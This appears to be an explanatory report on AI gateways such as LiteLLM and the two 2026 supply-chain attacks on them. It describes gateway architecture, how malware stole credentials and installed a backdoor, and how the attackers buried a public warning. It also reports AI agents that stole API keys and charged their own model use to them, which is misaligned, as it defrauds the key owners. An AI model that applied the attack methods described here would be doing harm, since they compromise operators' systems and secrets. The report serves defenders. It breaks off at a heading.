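# Supply-chain attacks on AI gateways and middleware

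## What an AI gateway is and how its software reaches users

An AI gateway is software that receives an application's requests to AI models, applies rules to them and forwards them to model providers, the companies that run the models. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic offers an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which other programs send text and receive answers. It bills by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. An application can call the API directly, but many organisations put a gateway in between so that all their applications share one route to several providers. Engineers and researchers also call a gateway a proxy, a relay or a large language model (LLM) router.

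The best-known example is LiteLLM, from the company BerriAI. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant open-source router. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026, in March and in October. The gateway's position in the flow of requests determines what those versions could reach, and the way gateway software is distributed determines who received them.

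### The path of a request

A company's support staff might use an assistant to summarise customers' letters. The assistant sends each letter to the gateway with a virtual key, a secret that the gateway has issued to this one application. The gateway checks the key first. According to LiteLLM's documentation page *Life of a Request*, LiteLLM looks for the key in a fast temporary store and turns to its database only if the key is missing there. It also checks that the key has budget left and applies traffic limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. In a deployment that Intel documents, the gateway rejects a request with an invalid key and returns an error. Intel's setup also stores earlier answers and, when a new request matches, returns the stored answer without calling a model.

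Before the gateway forwards a request, it may apply a guardrail, a check in the request path that inspects a prompt or an output and may block or change it. Red Hat's *Guardrails* lists two that are active by default on the company's demonstration platform, which runs LiteLLM. One blocks requests that contain social security numbers, credit card numbers, API keys or harmful content, and the other masks personal data in the model's answers. Both run inside the gateway's process. Other guardrails are outside services, so the gateway sends the text to yet another company. With Fiddler, for example, LiteLLM extracts the text from each request and sends it to Fiddler's servers to be checked.

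The timing of the check determines what it can do. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* lets operators run a check before the call to the model, alongside it, after it, or only on the logs afterward. Running the check alongside the call saves time, but LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* warns that such a check cannot reliably remove anything from the prompt, because the request may be sent before the edit is made. The check can still withhold the model's answer, but that does not stop a customer's bank details in the prompt from reaching the provider.

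The gateway then chooses an account with a provider and attaches the provider key, the secret an organisation uses to call and pay a model provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this step brokering: the gateway holds a pool of accounts and picks one for each request. The paper distinguishes brokering from routing, in which software decides which model best suits a question. In LiteLLM, several deployments of the same model can share the load. If one fails, the gateway retries on another, and if the whole group fails, it moves to the group the operator has named as a fallback. The gateway then translates the request into the chosen provider's format and sends it.

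The answer comes back along the same route, and a guardrail may inspect it on the way. Inspection is more complicated when an application asks for a streamed answer, as many do, because the text arrives piece by piece as the model produces it. With custom guardrails that operators write themselves, LiteLLM scans a streamed answer only after the user has received all of it, so the check can record a problem but cannot stop it. With Amazon's guardrail service, according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the gateway by default holds back the text until the complete answer has passed the scan, so the user waits and then receives it all at once. Whether output scanning can block a streamed answer therefore depends on how the company's guardrail handles streaming.

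Finally, after returning the answer, LiteLLM logs the cost and updates its traffic counts in the background, and it passes details of the exchange to any logging tools the operator has connected. A setting can keep message text out of those logs. If the operator leaves it off, prompts and answers may accumulate there and remain after the requests are complete.

### Where the encryption ends

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary websites, encrypts traffic between the application and the gateway. The gateway decrypts each request, works on it and sends it to the provider over a second TLS connection. Xie and colleagues point out that during each request, the complete exchange exists inside the gateway as plaintext, or readable text.

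A gateway has to read text in order to scan or translate it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, note that its operator can also change the instructions in a request, substitute a different model or edit the answer. The application has no ordinary way to notice. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found that no provider offers a cryptographic guarantee that the answer a customer receives is the one the model gave.

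A compromised gateway is more dangerous when the application is an agent, a program that lets a model act through tools. A coding agent sends the model a description of its tools, and the model replies with tool calls, such as a command to run on the developer's computer. These calls also pass through the gateway in plaintext, so an attacker who alters one there can run their own command on that computer.

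### What organisations gain, and the keys involved

Organisations accept this position because a gateway has practical benefits. Anthropic's guidance for companies that use its coding agent, Claude Code, lists several: the provider key stays on a server, usage can be traced to a developer or team, budgets and rate limits apply in one place, every request is recorded for auditors, and administrators can switch provider without reconfiguring each laptop. Guardrails are another benefit, because a safety check at the gateway covers every application behind it, whereas separate teams might each write their own or forget to.

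Some of these benefits depend on how the operator configures the gateway. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that budgets have no effect without a database. If the operator sets an overall spending cap without connecting a database, the gateway logs one warning at startup and keeps serving requests after spending exceeds the cap.

The gateway relies on three kinds of key, of which virtual keys normally give the least access. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* explains how an administrator can tie each one to particular models, a budget and an expiry date, so a leaked virtual key does limited damage and the administrator can block it without affecting other keys. Anyone who steals a provider key can call the provider directly, outside the gateway's budgets and logs. The master key gives administrative control of the gateway, including the power to create virtual keys. In LiteLLM, a virtual key that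 belongs to an administrator also carries that person's powers over keys, users and teams unless someone restricts it.

LiteLLM keeps its virtual keys and budget records in a Postgres database. Provider keys may be in the server's settings or in storage, and LiteLLM's *Production rollout* tells operators to set a salt key, a secret the gateway uses to encrypt stored credentials. Encryption protects these credentials if someone steals a copy of the database, but it does much less against malicious code inside the gateway, because the gateway has to decrypt a provider key to use it.

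### Kinds of gateway

The simplest form is a library, a package of code that a developer builds into an application. The LiteLLM request path described above starts at a server, but its last step is a call to LiteLLM's own Python library, which translates one common format into those of more than 100 providers. A developer can use the library without the server, in which case there is no separate machine, there are no virtual keys, and the provider keys sit with the application itself. Because both uses rely on the same code, a malicious change to the package can affect people who run a gateway as well as people who use only the library.

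A self-hosted server is a gateway that an organisation runs on its own machines or in its own cloud account, as in the customer letters example. The organisation chooses the version, holds the provider keys and decides what else the server can reach. Anthropic includes a self-hosted gateway in Claude Code, so some companies already have gateway software on their machines without adopting a separate product.

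With a managed service, a vendor runs the gateway for its customers. For example, Cloudflare's AI Gateway runs on Cloudflare's global network. The customer no longer installs or controls updates.

A router service is a gateway run by an outside party that sells or gives away access to models. It differs from a managed service mainly in whose accounts the requests use. Customers pay the router service, which calls the providers through accounts it chooses, and they usually cannot see what it sends to the providers. Router services range from large, well-known companies to sellers on online marketplaces. OpenRouter, one of the large ones, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues write that people use the smaller services for lower prices, easier payment or models that are unavailable in their region.

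### How the software arrives

Gateway code starts in a source repository, which stores the program's text and the history of every change. LiteLLM's repository is public, on the website GitHub. When the maintainers publish a new version, a series of automated steps called a release pipeline tests, builds, signs and uploads it. The pipeline runs on its own machines, uses tools from other projects and often holds a publishing token, a stored secret that lets its holder upload new versions. The signature ties a file to the pipeline that produced it but doesn't guarantee that the code inside is safe. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline produced and signed a malicious release.

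The finished version goes to a package registry, a public store from which users install programs. The main registry for Python software is PyPI, where users can fetch a package with a single command. The code in the registry need not match the code in the repository. In the March attack, the attackers uploaded the malicious versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal releases on GitHub, so a careful reader of the public source code would have found nothing wrong.

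Operators of a gateway server often use a container image instead, a file that bundles the program with nearly everything it needs to run. Docker Hub is the best-known source of these images. An image keeps the package versions that were current when it was built. This protects its users from malicious versions released later, but an image built while a malicious version was current carries that version to every machine that uses it.

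Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, the security company's analysis of the March attack, gives 3.4 million downloads a day for the LiteLLM package, and Fu and colleagues count over 240 million downloads of images from Docker Hub. These figures don't measure the number of users, because automated systems reinstall the same software each time they test or build a program, perhaps many times a day. But those repeat installations are what matter for an attack through the registry. An installer generally takes the newest version unless configured otherwise, so a malicious release can reach many systems even if it is the newest for only a few hours.

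Many people install LiteLLM without choosing it, because another package they install depends on it. Each package declares the other packages it needs, called dependencies, and the installer fetches them automatically, along with their own dependencies. Trend Micro reports that on the day of the March attack, the maintainers of DSPy, MLflow, OpenHands, CrewAI and Arize Phoenix, all tools for building or monitoring AI applications, proposed changes to keep the malicious versions out. Callum McMahon, the FutureSearch researcher who discovered the attack, had LiteLLM on his laptop as an indirect dependency of a plugin he was testing for the code editor Cursor, so a security team's list of its company's gateways would not have included his machine.

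### Supply-chain attacks and what they are confused with

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. The attacker gains control of something upstream, such as a maintainer's account, a publishing token or a tool in the release pipeline, and uses it to place malicious code in an otherwise normal release. The victims' own installers then fetch the code and run it with whatever access the real program would have had.

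This differs from the other ways in which a gateway, or the model behind it, can be turned against its users:

| Route | The attacker's way in | The gateway's code | The gateway's operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack | A release, or something used to make it | Malicious on arrival | Honest |
| Exploited flaw | A crafted request to a running gateway | Genuine, but with a mistake in it | Honest |
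| Dishonest operator | Running the gateway | Whatever the operator prefers | Dishonest |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | Genuine | Honest |

To exploit a flaw in a gateway, such as a bug that lets them skip the virtual key check, attackers must reach the gateway over a network. A malicious release can compromise even a gateway that accepts no outside traffic. The usual advice for flaws is to update quickly, but this is harmful when a release is malicious, because those who update fastest install it first. Any update policy has to trade one risk against the other.

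Some operators are dishonest. Liu and colleagues tested 428 router services and found that nine injected malicious code into answers. In their paper's subtitle, they describe these as attacks on the "LLM supply chain", which is fair in the sense that a router service is a supplier, but the term blurs a practical difference. Someone worried about a dishonest operator needs a way to verify what the operator runs, or a different operator, while an honest company that installs a malicious release needs control over its own installations. Wu and colleagues list compromise of the gateway's software separately from misconduct by the people who run it.

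Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. As Fu and colleagues stress, a compromised gateway does not need to influence the model, because it can replace a harmless answer after the model has produced it. Guardrails that look for hidden instructions therefore address a different problem. If the gateway is running a malicious release, they may also run in the same process as the attacker's code, which can act after they finish.

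One route can lead to another. A malicious release gives an outsider the same power over a gateway that a dishonest operator would have, even if the real operator is honest. If a router service installs that release, the release also exposes the prompts of the service's customers, who have installed nothing themselves.

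## Why a gateway is worth attacking

A malicious release can turn almost any program into a thief, so two attacks on LiteLLM do not by themselves show that gateways are special targets. The argument that they are has five premises:

1. A gateway holds many keys.
2. It reads prompts and outputs.
3. It can change them.
4. One release of its software reaches many organisations.
5. Organisations trust that software and watch it less closely than the models and data it guards.

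A single gateway is valuable to an attacker because of the keys it holds and the traffic it carries, though the evidence is much better for the keys than for the traffic. Wide distribution multiplies that value, and poor monitoring lowers the attacker's risk.

### Keys and what they sell for

An attacker who compromises a LiteLLM server can get an organisation's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and other providers at once, which Trend Micro calls concentration of risk. This applies less to the LiteLLM library, which doesn't store keys centrally.

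Provider keys have a cash value because of LLMjacking, a name the security company Sysdig coined in May 2024 for using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) describes an attack Sysdig observed, in which intruders got in through a flaw in a web framework, stole Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials and used a script to test which models each credential could reach. The script worked with a simple gateway program, which would let the thieves sell access without handing over the credentials. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day.

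Two years later the bills were larger. Researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found that one group breaks into companies and another pools and resells the stolen access (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, 2026). One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. An attacker who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. Jet Night would need some 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill. The service has had several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys, so it needs a steady supply of new keys.

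A gateway attracts attackers because it can store keys for several providers. In one 2026 case, an attacker exploited a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Amazon's researchers also found a campaign, beginning on 3 October 2026, in which attackers used AI agents to search for exposed AI applications and extract their stored keys. The attackers prioritized gateways that could hold credentials for several providers, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents charged their own model use to the stolen keys while searching for more.

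Amazon reconstructed the campaign from records that the agents sent to its decoy servers, and it could not verify every theft described in those records. The attackers relied on default passwords, exposed settings and known flaws rather than malicious releases. The campaign is good evidence that thieves want what gateways store, but it does not show that they will attack the supply chain to get it.

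### Traffic the gateway reads and can change

A gateway handles API keys as well as questions and answers. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug in how it logged guardrail results. If a custom guardrail returned the full request, the log could include the request's headers, with API keys in readable form. Administrators with access to the spending logs could see the keys, as could anyone with access to a connected monitoring system. This exposure was accidental, but malicious code in a gateway could collect the same headers.

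Another accident shows how hard it can be to notice a changed request. In July 2026, two LiteLLM versions moved certain instructions to a different place in requests that Claude Code sent through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. The answers stayed correct, and the only symptoms were less prompt caching and higher bills. Prompt caching lets a provider reuse text it has already processed and charge less for it. Among the customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that benefited from caching fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. LiteLLM fixed the fault after six days.

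Both accidents confirm that gateway code has this access, but they do not show that the attackers used it. The known details of the two supply-chain attacks suggest that the attackers sought credentials instead. Neither Trend Micro's analysis of March nor Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes code that copied or altered live traffic. Both malicious releases could download further programs that might have done this, but Trend Micro found no confirmed case of it in March. In October, researchers at Socket, a supply-chain security company, checked the file meant to list where infected machines should download more code and found it empty. So far, the documented cases of deliberate tampering come from dishonest router services.

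### How far one release reaches

LiteLLM's download figures changed little between the two attacks. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported more than 95 million a month in March 2026, and Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reported 97 million in October. Socket's October figure of about 23 million a week is roughly the same rate.

Only some of these downloads are of the newest version. The malicious October release was on PyPI for about 100 minutes. At 23 million downloads a week, all versions together would average about 230,000 downloads in that time. The security company Wiz put downloads of the malicious version at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. This suggests that around four in five downloads were of older versions, although the comparison is rough because traffic varies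 over the day. Still, 49,000 is a large number for such a short time, and it excludes the container images that carried the same code.

Server counts come closer to measuring how many organisations run a gateway. Techzine reports that the security company Hunt.io found over 33,000 internet-facing LiteLLM installations at the time of the March attack. One organisation may run several, and the count omits gateways on internal networks, which a malicious release can still reach. Wiz, using a broader measure, found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it analysed.

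The number of victims is harder to establish. In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in March and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security attributes the archive to the LiteLLM attack. But SOCRadar, a security vendor, reports that analysis from the same month traced the theft to a five-day series of compromises that began with a security scanner called Trivy and ended with LiteLLM. Some of the affected organisations may never have installed a malicious version of LiteLLM, so the total may overstate the number of victims of the LiteLLM attack.

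### How closely organisations watch the software

The claim that gateways are poorly monitored rests mostly on professional opinion. Mateo Rojas-Carulla of Check Point, whose researchers found two critical flaws in LiteLLM, told Cybernews that the industry has largely concentrated on securing AI models and that the infrastructure around them matters just as much. His colleagues warn that many organisations do not know they run LiteLLM, which is plausible because it is often installed as a dependency of other software. However, Check Point sells security products, and its researchers offer no measurement of how closely companies monitor gateways compared with models.

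AWS runs a worldwide network of decoy servers that record attacks. According to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts on the other technologies AWS monitors rose by only about 80%. The median time between switching on a new decoy and seeing the first AI exploit fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. AWS lists model gateways among the systems that attract attackers because they may hold cloud credentials and connect to sensitive data. However, the counts cover AI software in general, and they track attempts to exploit flaws in running systems, not malicious releases.

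No security tool caught the malicious code in the March attack on LiteLLM. A researcher found it because a mistake by the attackers made machines start runaway processes until they failed. Still, PyPI withdrew the malicious versions within hours in both LiteLLM attacks. Outside researchers evidently watch the public registry closely, even if many companies pay little attention to the copies they have installed.

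### Whether the attackers chose a gateway

The March attackers may have hit LiteLLM simply because they had access to it. The group, known as TeamPCP, had already compromised Trivy, which LiteLLM's release pipeline used. This gave them LiteLLM's publishing token, along with other projects' secrets. Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and calls its pattern of victims opportunistic.

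The group's other actions fit this reading. A few days before the LiteLLM attack, it released a worm (a self-spreading program) that used each stolen token to publish malicious versions of every package the token gave access to. The worm infected 28 packages in under a minute, too fast for anyone to consider what each package did. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, researchers tied the group to a malicious version of a package from Telnyx, a communications company unrelated to AI gateways.

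"The pattern is deliberate," Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs said in comments that ITPro published. Raj points out that the group attacked Trivy, then KICS, a tool that checks the settings of cloud systems, and then LiteLLM. All three run in places likely to contain valuable credentials. Raj's colleague Henrik Plate makes the narrower claim, in an interview with Williams (2026) in *AI Autopsy*, that LiteLLM was attractive because it was popular and close to secrets, whether or not the attackers cared about AI. Popularity may well have mattered. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that researchers worked out which project the group had hit from a clue that read "+35k stars", the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked it.

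The attack could have been both opportunistic and deliberate. Attackers with a collection of stolen tokens still have to choose which ones deserve individual effort, and TeamPCP put effort into LiteLLM. It registered a web address resembling LiteLLM's own to receive the stolen data, and in the first malicious version it placed its code in the file that starts the gateway server. Thirteen minutes later, it published a second version whose code ran whenever Python started, even on machines that never used LiteLLM. The change suggests that the group wanted to reach as many machines as possible, whether or not they were gateways. Opportunity and closeness to secrets explain the March attack well enough, and there is little sign that TeamPCP chose LiteLLM because it was a gateway.

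The October attacker showed a clearer interest in access to models, though chance may again have played a part, since the attacker got in with a master key that LiteLLM's developers had published by mistake and failed to revoke. The malicious code searched for the login files of AI coding tools, including Codex, Claude and Cursor. It also queried the database table where a LiteLLM server stores provider keys, so its author knew what a gateway holds. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker began testing whether stolen AWS credentials could reach models on Bedrock, activity that Wiz links to LLMjacking.

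If attackers choose victims opportunistically, based partly on which tokens they happen to hold, a company that runs a gateway is still at risk. That risk depends on how well the gateway's developers protect their release pipeline, which the company cannot control.

### What only a gateway could yield

Even an attacker who chose the target deliberately might have done as well with another popular package. Greg Crowley, head of information security at eSentire, told Williams that the March attack was an ordinary supply-chain and credentials problem "wearing an AI label", although he accepted that AI systems are often closer to sensitive data.

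Testing this objection requires separating host secrets from gateway secrets. Host secrets are on the machine whatever it is used for, and any malicious program running there may be able to take them. They include cloud logins and the SSH keys engineers use to log in to servers. Gateway secrets are there because the machine runs a gateway. They are the provider keys in the gateway's database and the live traffic passing through it. Provider keys in a machine's settings fall between the two, since any application that calls a model directly may have one.

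| What an attacker could take | Where it is found | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH keys and cloud logins | Many developers' machines and servers | Collected | Collected; attacker later tested AWS logins |
| Provider keys in settings | Any machine that calls models | Collected where present | Sought, along with login files for AI coding tools |
| Provider keys in the gateway's database | Gateways | No known attempt to read the key table | Malicious code queried the table; success unproven |
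| Live prompts and answers | Gateways | No known theft | No known theft |

The objection largely holds for the March attack. Trend Micro found that the malicious code in LiteLLM targeted the same credentials as the code TeamPCP had used elsewhere in the campaign. It searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cryptocurrency wallets, which have nothing to do with AI models. Many gateway servers were also unaffected. In its *Security Update*, LiteLLM said the attack did not affect users of its official container image, because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions and did not rely on the malicious packages.

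A gateway server installed from PyPI was still a more valuable target than an ordinary machine. The March code copied the server's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start and that often contain passwords and keys. On a gateway, these could include provider keys for a whole company and perhaps the master key, and the code needed no gateway-specific features to steal them. The same code in an unrelated package would probably have found fewer such keys on most of the machines it reached.

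In October the attacker did try to steal gateway secrets. The malicious version spread through container images as well as PyPI, so it could reach servers that the March attack had missed, and it included a query that would only have worked on a machine with access to a LiteLLM database. Socket's researchers caution that the query proves what the attacker intended but not that it succeeded. The AWS credentials that the attacker tested were host secrets, which came from build machines and from servers running Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. A cloud login that can reach Bedrock is enough for LLMjacking, so a thief who wants free use of models does not necessarily need a gateway's stored keys.

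The objection therefore explains most of the confirmed theft, but not everything the October attacker wanted. A gateway can give a thief secrets that other packages cannot, and there is evidence of one attempt to steal some of them through a malicious release.

### Earlier attacks through trusted tools

Attackers used trusted management and build tools in this way before AI gateways became common. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had planted malicious code in Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program. SolarWinds' own systems built and signed the altered program, and up to 18,000 customers received it as a normal update. The intruders then spied on only a small fraction of those customers, including several US government departments. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

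The 2021 attack on Codecov was closer to what happened to LiteLLM in March. Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover, and customers run it on their build machines. An attacker altered one of Codecov's scripts so that it copied the environment variables on those machines, including passwords and keys, and sent them to an outside server. The altered script was in use for about two months before a customer noticed that its fingerprint did not match the one Codecov had published.

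Orion and Codecov's script were valuable to attackers because customers trusted them and they ran close to important systems or secrets, and the same is true of gateways. The October attack on LiteLLM resembled SolarWinds in that the developer's own pipeline signed the malicious release, but the attacker appears to have wanted something easier to sell. Spying on a company takes skilled people and time, which helps explain why the SolarWinds intruders pursued so few of the organisations they could have entered. Exploiting stolen access to models takes much less work, because a script can test thousands of keys and a reseller can put the working ones to use the same day. A larger share of the victims may therefore end up paying for the theft.

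## March 2026: a security scanner leads attackers to LiteLLM

The March attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security. Trivy searches software for known flaws and for passwords developers left in files by mistake, and thousands of projects run it automatically in their release pipelines. A group called TeamPCP put malicious code into Trivy on 19 March 2026, into Checkmarx's KICS on 23 March and into LiteLLM on 24 March. The group used credentials stolen from one project to get into others.

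### How the attackers got into Trivy

In November 2025, an automated checker flagged a dangerous setting in a workflow of Trivy, Aqua's vulnerability scanner, but the developers ignored the warning, according to Xakep's *Взлом Trivy. Как атака на сканер уязвимостей привела к эффекту домино* (2026). The setting let code proposed by outsiders run with the project's permissions and access to its secrets. In February 2026, an automated account named hackerbot-claw used it to steal an access token that covered all of Aqua's repositories. The intruder then deleted all 178 published versions of Trivy and briefly made its repository private.

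It is unclear whether TeamPCP ran this first attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* treats hackerbot-claw, which used an AI agent to help choose targets, as one of the group's tools. Xakep leaves open the possibility that hackerbot-claw belonged to someone else, whose access TeamPCP later used.

Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days. An intruder who still held a working token during that time could have copied the new secrets as Aqua issued them, according to the company's statement in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

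On 19 March the attackers returned and moved all but one of the version tags for Trivy's automated scanning step to malicious code. A version tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and many projects use one to choose which version of the step to run. Projects that had used the same tag for months now received the attackers' program, and nothing alerted the maintainers because moving a tag creates no new release. The attackers also published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

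### Why a scanner could read the publishing token

A release pipeline runs on a temporary machine called a runner. The runner receives the secrets needed for the release, often as environment variables, which programs on the runner can generally read even if they don't need them. Scanners tend to have especially wide access, and Trend Micro notes that they are designed to read environment variables, configuration files and even the runner's memory.

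Snyk reports that LiteLLM's pipeline installed the Trivy security scanner without pinning its version, so it accepted a malicious release. The token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI was in the same environment, and the altered scanner sent it to the attackers.

The theft depended on how LiteLLM had arranged its pipeline as well as on the breach at Aqua. A scanner needs to read the code it checks but does not need the token that publishes that code, so a project can scan on one machine and publish from another. The pipeline that LiteLLM introduced at the end of March separates its environments.

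With the token, the attackers could publish new versions of LiteLLM without using the pipeline. A PyPI token of this kind works until someone revokes it, and PyPI doesn't check that uploaded files match the public source code. LiteLLM concluded that the attackers uploaded both versions directly and that nobody had pushed malicious code to the main branch of its repository. The attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, so they may have been able to change the source as well, but uploading straight to PyPI left less for other developers to notice.

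An August report by CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, instead described the poisoned build itself as producing and publishing the releases. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that its evidence covers how the attackers obtained the credential, while LiteLLM's covers how they used it. The official Python advisory on the attack gives the same sequence, in which Trivy exposed a token and the attackers then used it to upload the two versions.

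### One theft, several projects

The evidence points to Trivy as the common source of the KICS and LiteLLM compromises, although the dates suggest a relay from Trivy to KICS to LiteLLM. Checkmarx says the attackers got into its GitHub repositories with credentials obtained through the Trivy attack. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious releases of LiteLLM and, three days later, Telnyx to a token exposed through Trivy. The attackers probably did not need KICS to reach LiteLLM. The main thing they carried over from it was a web address imitating Checkmarx's, which they set up for the KICS attack and reused in the LiteLLM malware.

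The attackers were also preparing to attack LiteLLM by 23 March, when they registered the address that would receive its users' data. Snyk lists the theft of the publishing token under 24 March, but the attackers probably already had it by the 23rd, or at least knew they could get it.

Over a longer period, the campaign did work as a relay. Andy Greenberg, a journalist quoted in Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026), describes a cycle in which the group plants malware in a tool that programmers use. The malware steals publishing credentials from programmers who install it and write tools of their own, and the group uses those credentials to release malicious versions of their tools. In May a developer at GitHub installed an extension that TeamPCP had compromised, and the group then claimed to have broken into at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories.

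This cycle explains why a small project can matter to the security of a large one. A token left valid at Aqua in early March affected what LiteLLM's users installed three weeks later, even though they had no relationship with Aqua and many had probably never heard of Trivy.

### What the two versions did

The malicious code in LiteLLM worked in three stages. It first collected the secrets on the machine, including SSH keys and cloud logins. On machines in Amazon's cloud, it also looked for secrets stored outside the machine by querying the services that Amazon's customers use to store passwords.

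The malicious code then encrypted what it had found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, the address registered the day before. A network rule that blocked unknown destinations could have stopped this transfer. The malicious code in Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM contained the same public encryption key, which Snyk considers the strongest technical evidence that the same group was behind all three attacks.

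The last stage installed a back door, disguised as a system monitoring service, to preserve the attackers' access. The back door contacted their server every five minutes and would run any program the server supplied. When Snyk examined it, the server was returning links to YouTube videos, so the back door was idle, but the attackers could have switched to a real program at any time.

If the code found a login for Kubernetes, the container-management system, it read every secret in the cluster that the login could reach. It then tried to start a container with full privileges on each of the cluster's machines and install the back door there. One infected gateway with an overly powerful login could therefore give the attackers access to machines that had never run LiteLLM.

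Version 1.82.7 did all this only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway server, so someone who used LiteLLM purely as a library might never have triggered it. Version 1.82.8 removed that limit by adding a startup file. Each time Python starts, it reads certain small files in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files normally tell Python where to find other code, but they can also contain instructions that Python runs immediately. Once the attackers' file was installed, any use of Python on the machine launched the malware, including use by the package installer and the background helpers in code editors. On a build machine, the malware could run during later build steps even if LiteLLM itself never started.

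Checking the files' hashes would not have exposed the tampering, because a hash check confirms that a download matches the file listed on PyPI, and the attackers had used a valid token to publish their files there under LiteLLM's name. Installations pinned to an earlier version were safe because they never downloaded the new files.

### The bug that exposed the attack

Because of a mistake in the startup file, each copy of Python that the malware launched read the same file and launched another copy. Callum McMahon's laptop ran out of memory and stopped responding shortly after his editor plugin installed LiteLLM. He traced the problem to the new package and posted a public warning on GitHub at 11:48 UTC, 56 minutes after version 1.82.8 appeared.

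Version 1.82.7 had no startup file and therefore no such loop. Adding the file let the attackers reach more machines, but it also made those machines crash. If the attackers had stopped at 1.82.7, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

Starting at 12:44, the attackers tried to bury the warning by posting 88 comments from 73 accounts on McMahon's GitHub page within 102 seconds. The accounts belonged to real developers whose logins had been stolen, and about three quarters of them had also been used to flood discussion of the Trivy attack. Someone using the LiteLLM maintainer's account then closed the page as "not planned". By that time people were discussing the attack on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and other users opened a replacement page on GitHub about an hour later.

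### How long the versions were available

Accounts disagree about how long the two versions were available to install. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and most later news reports repeat that figure. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, a post on a site for developers, gives a similar time and a download count for that period. PyPI and Snyk give far longer periods.

| Account | Time available | PyPI blocks the package (UTC) | Downloads |
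|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | About 11:19 (calculated) | Not given |
| BestHub | 46 minutes | 11:25 | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 to 13:24 (calculated) | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 | Not given |

PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI runs the registry, received the reports and blocked the package itself. Its figure also fits the public record, unlike the shorter ones. Those would mean that PyPI acted at 11:19 or 11:25, before McMahon published his warning and more than half an hour before the first complaint in PyPI's own timeline. That complaint came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to act. The calculated time in the table is a range because PyPI does not specify which of the two uploads it counted from. Snyk's time is approximate and only slightly later.

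The download counts differ largely because they cover different periods. BestHub's works out at about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780, so the two counts could easily describe the same event. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version automatically, about twice the share suggested by the rough figures for October. As with LiteLLM's ordinary download figures, the 119,000 downloads cannot be read as the number of organisations infected.

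LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check for infection, which covers a longer period than its estimate of the exposure implies.

### Who was spared

The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM Cloud, the company's managed service, or anyone who had installed the program from its source code on GitHub. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were also safe because its dependencies were pinned, as were people who already had version 1.82.6 or earlier and did not upgrade that day. Aider, a coding assistant that relies on LiteLLM, was unaffected because its developers had specified an exact version.

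Operators who built their own image from the newest LiteLLM release while it was malicious had no such protection. Still, the attack missed many production gateways and hit build machines and developers' laptops that downloaded a fresh copy of the package. The data that surfaced in August contains many files from build machines.

### Confirmed breaches and the August archive

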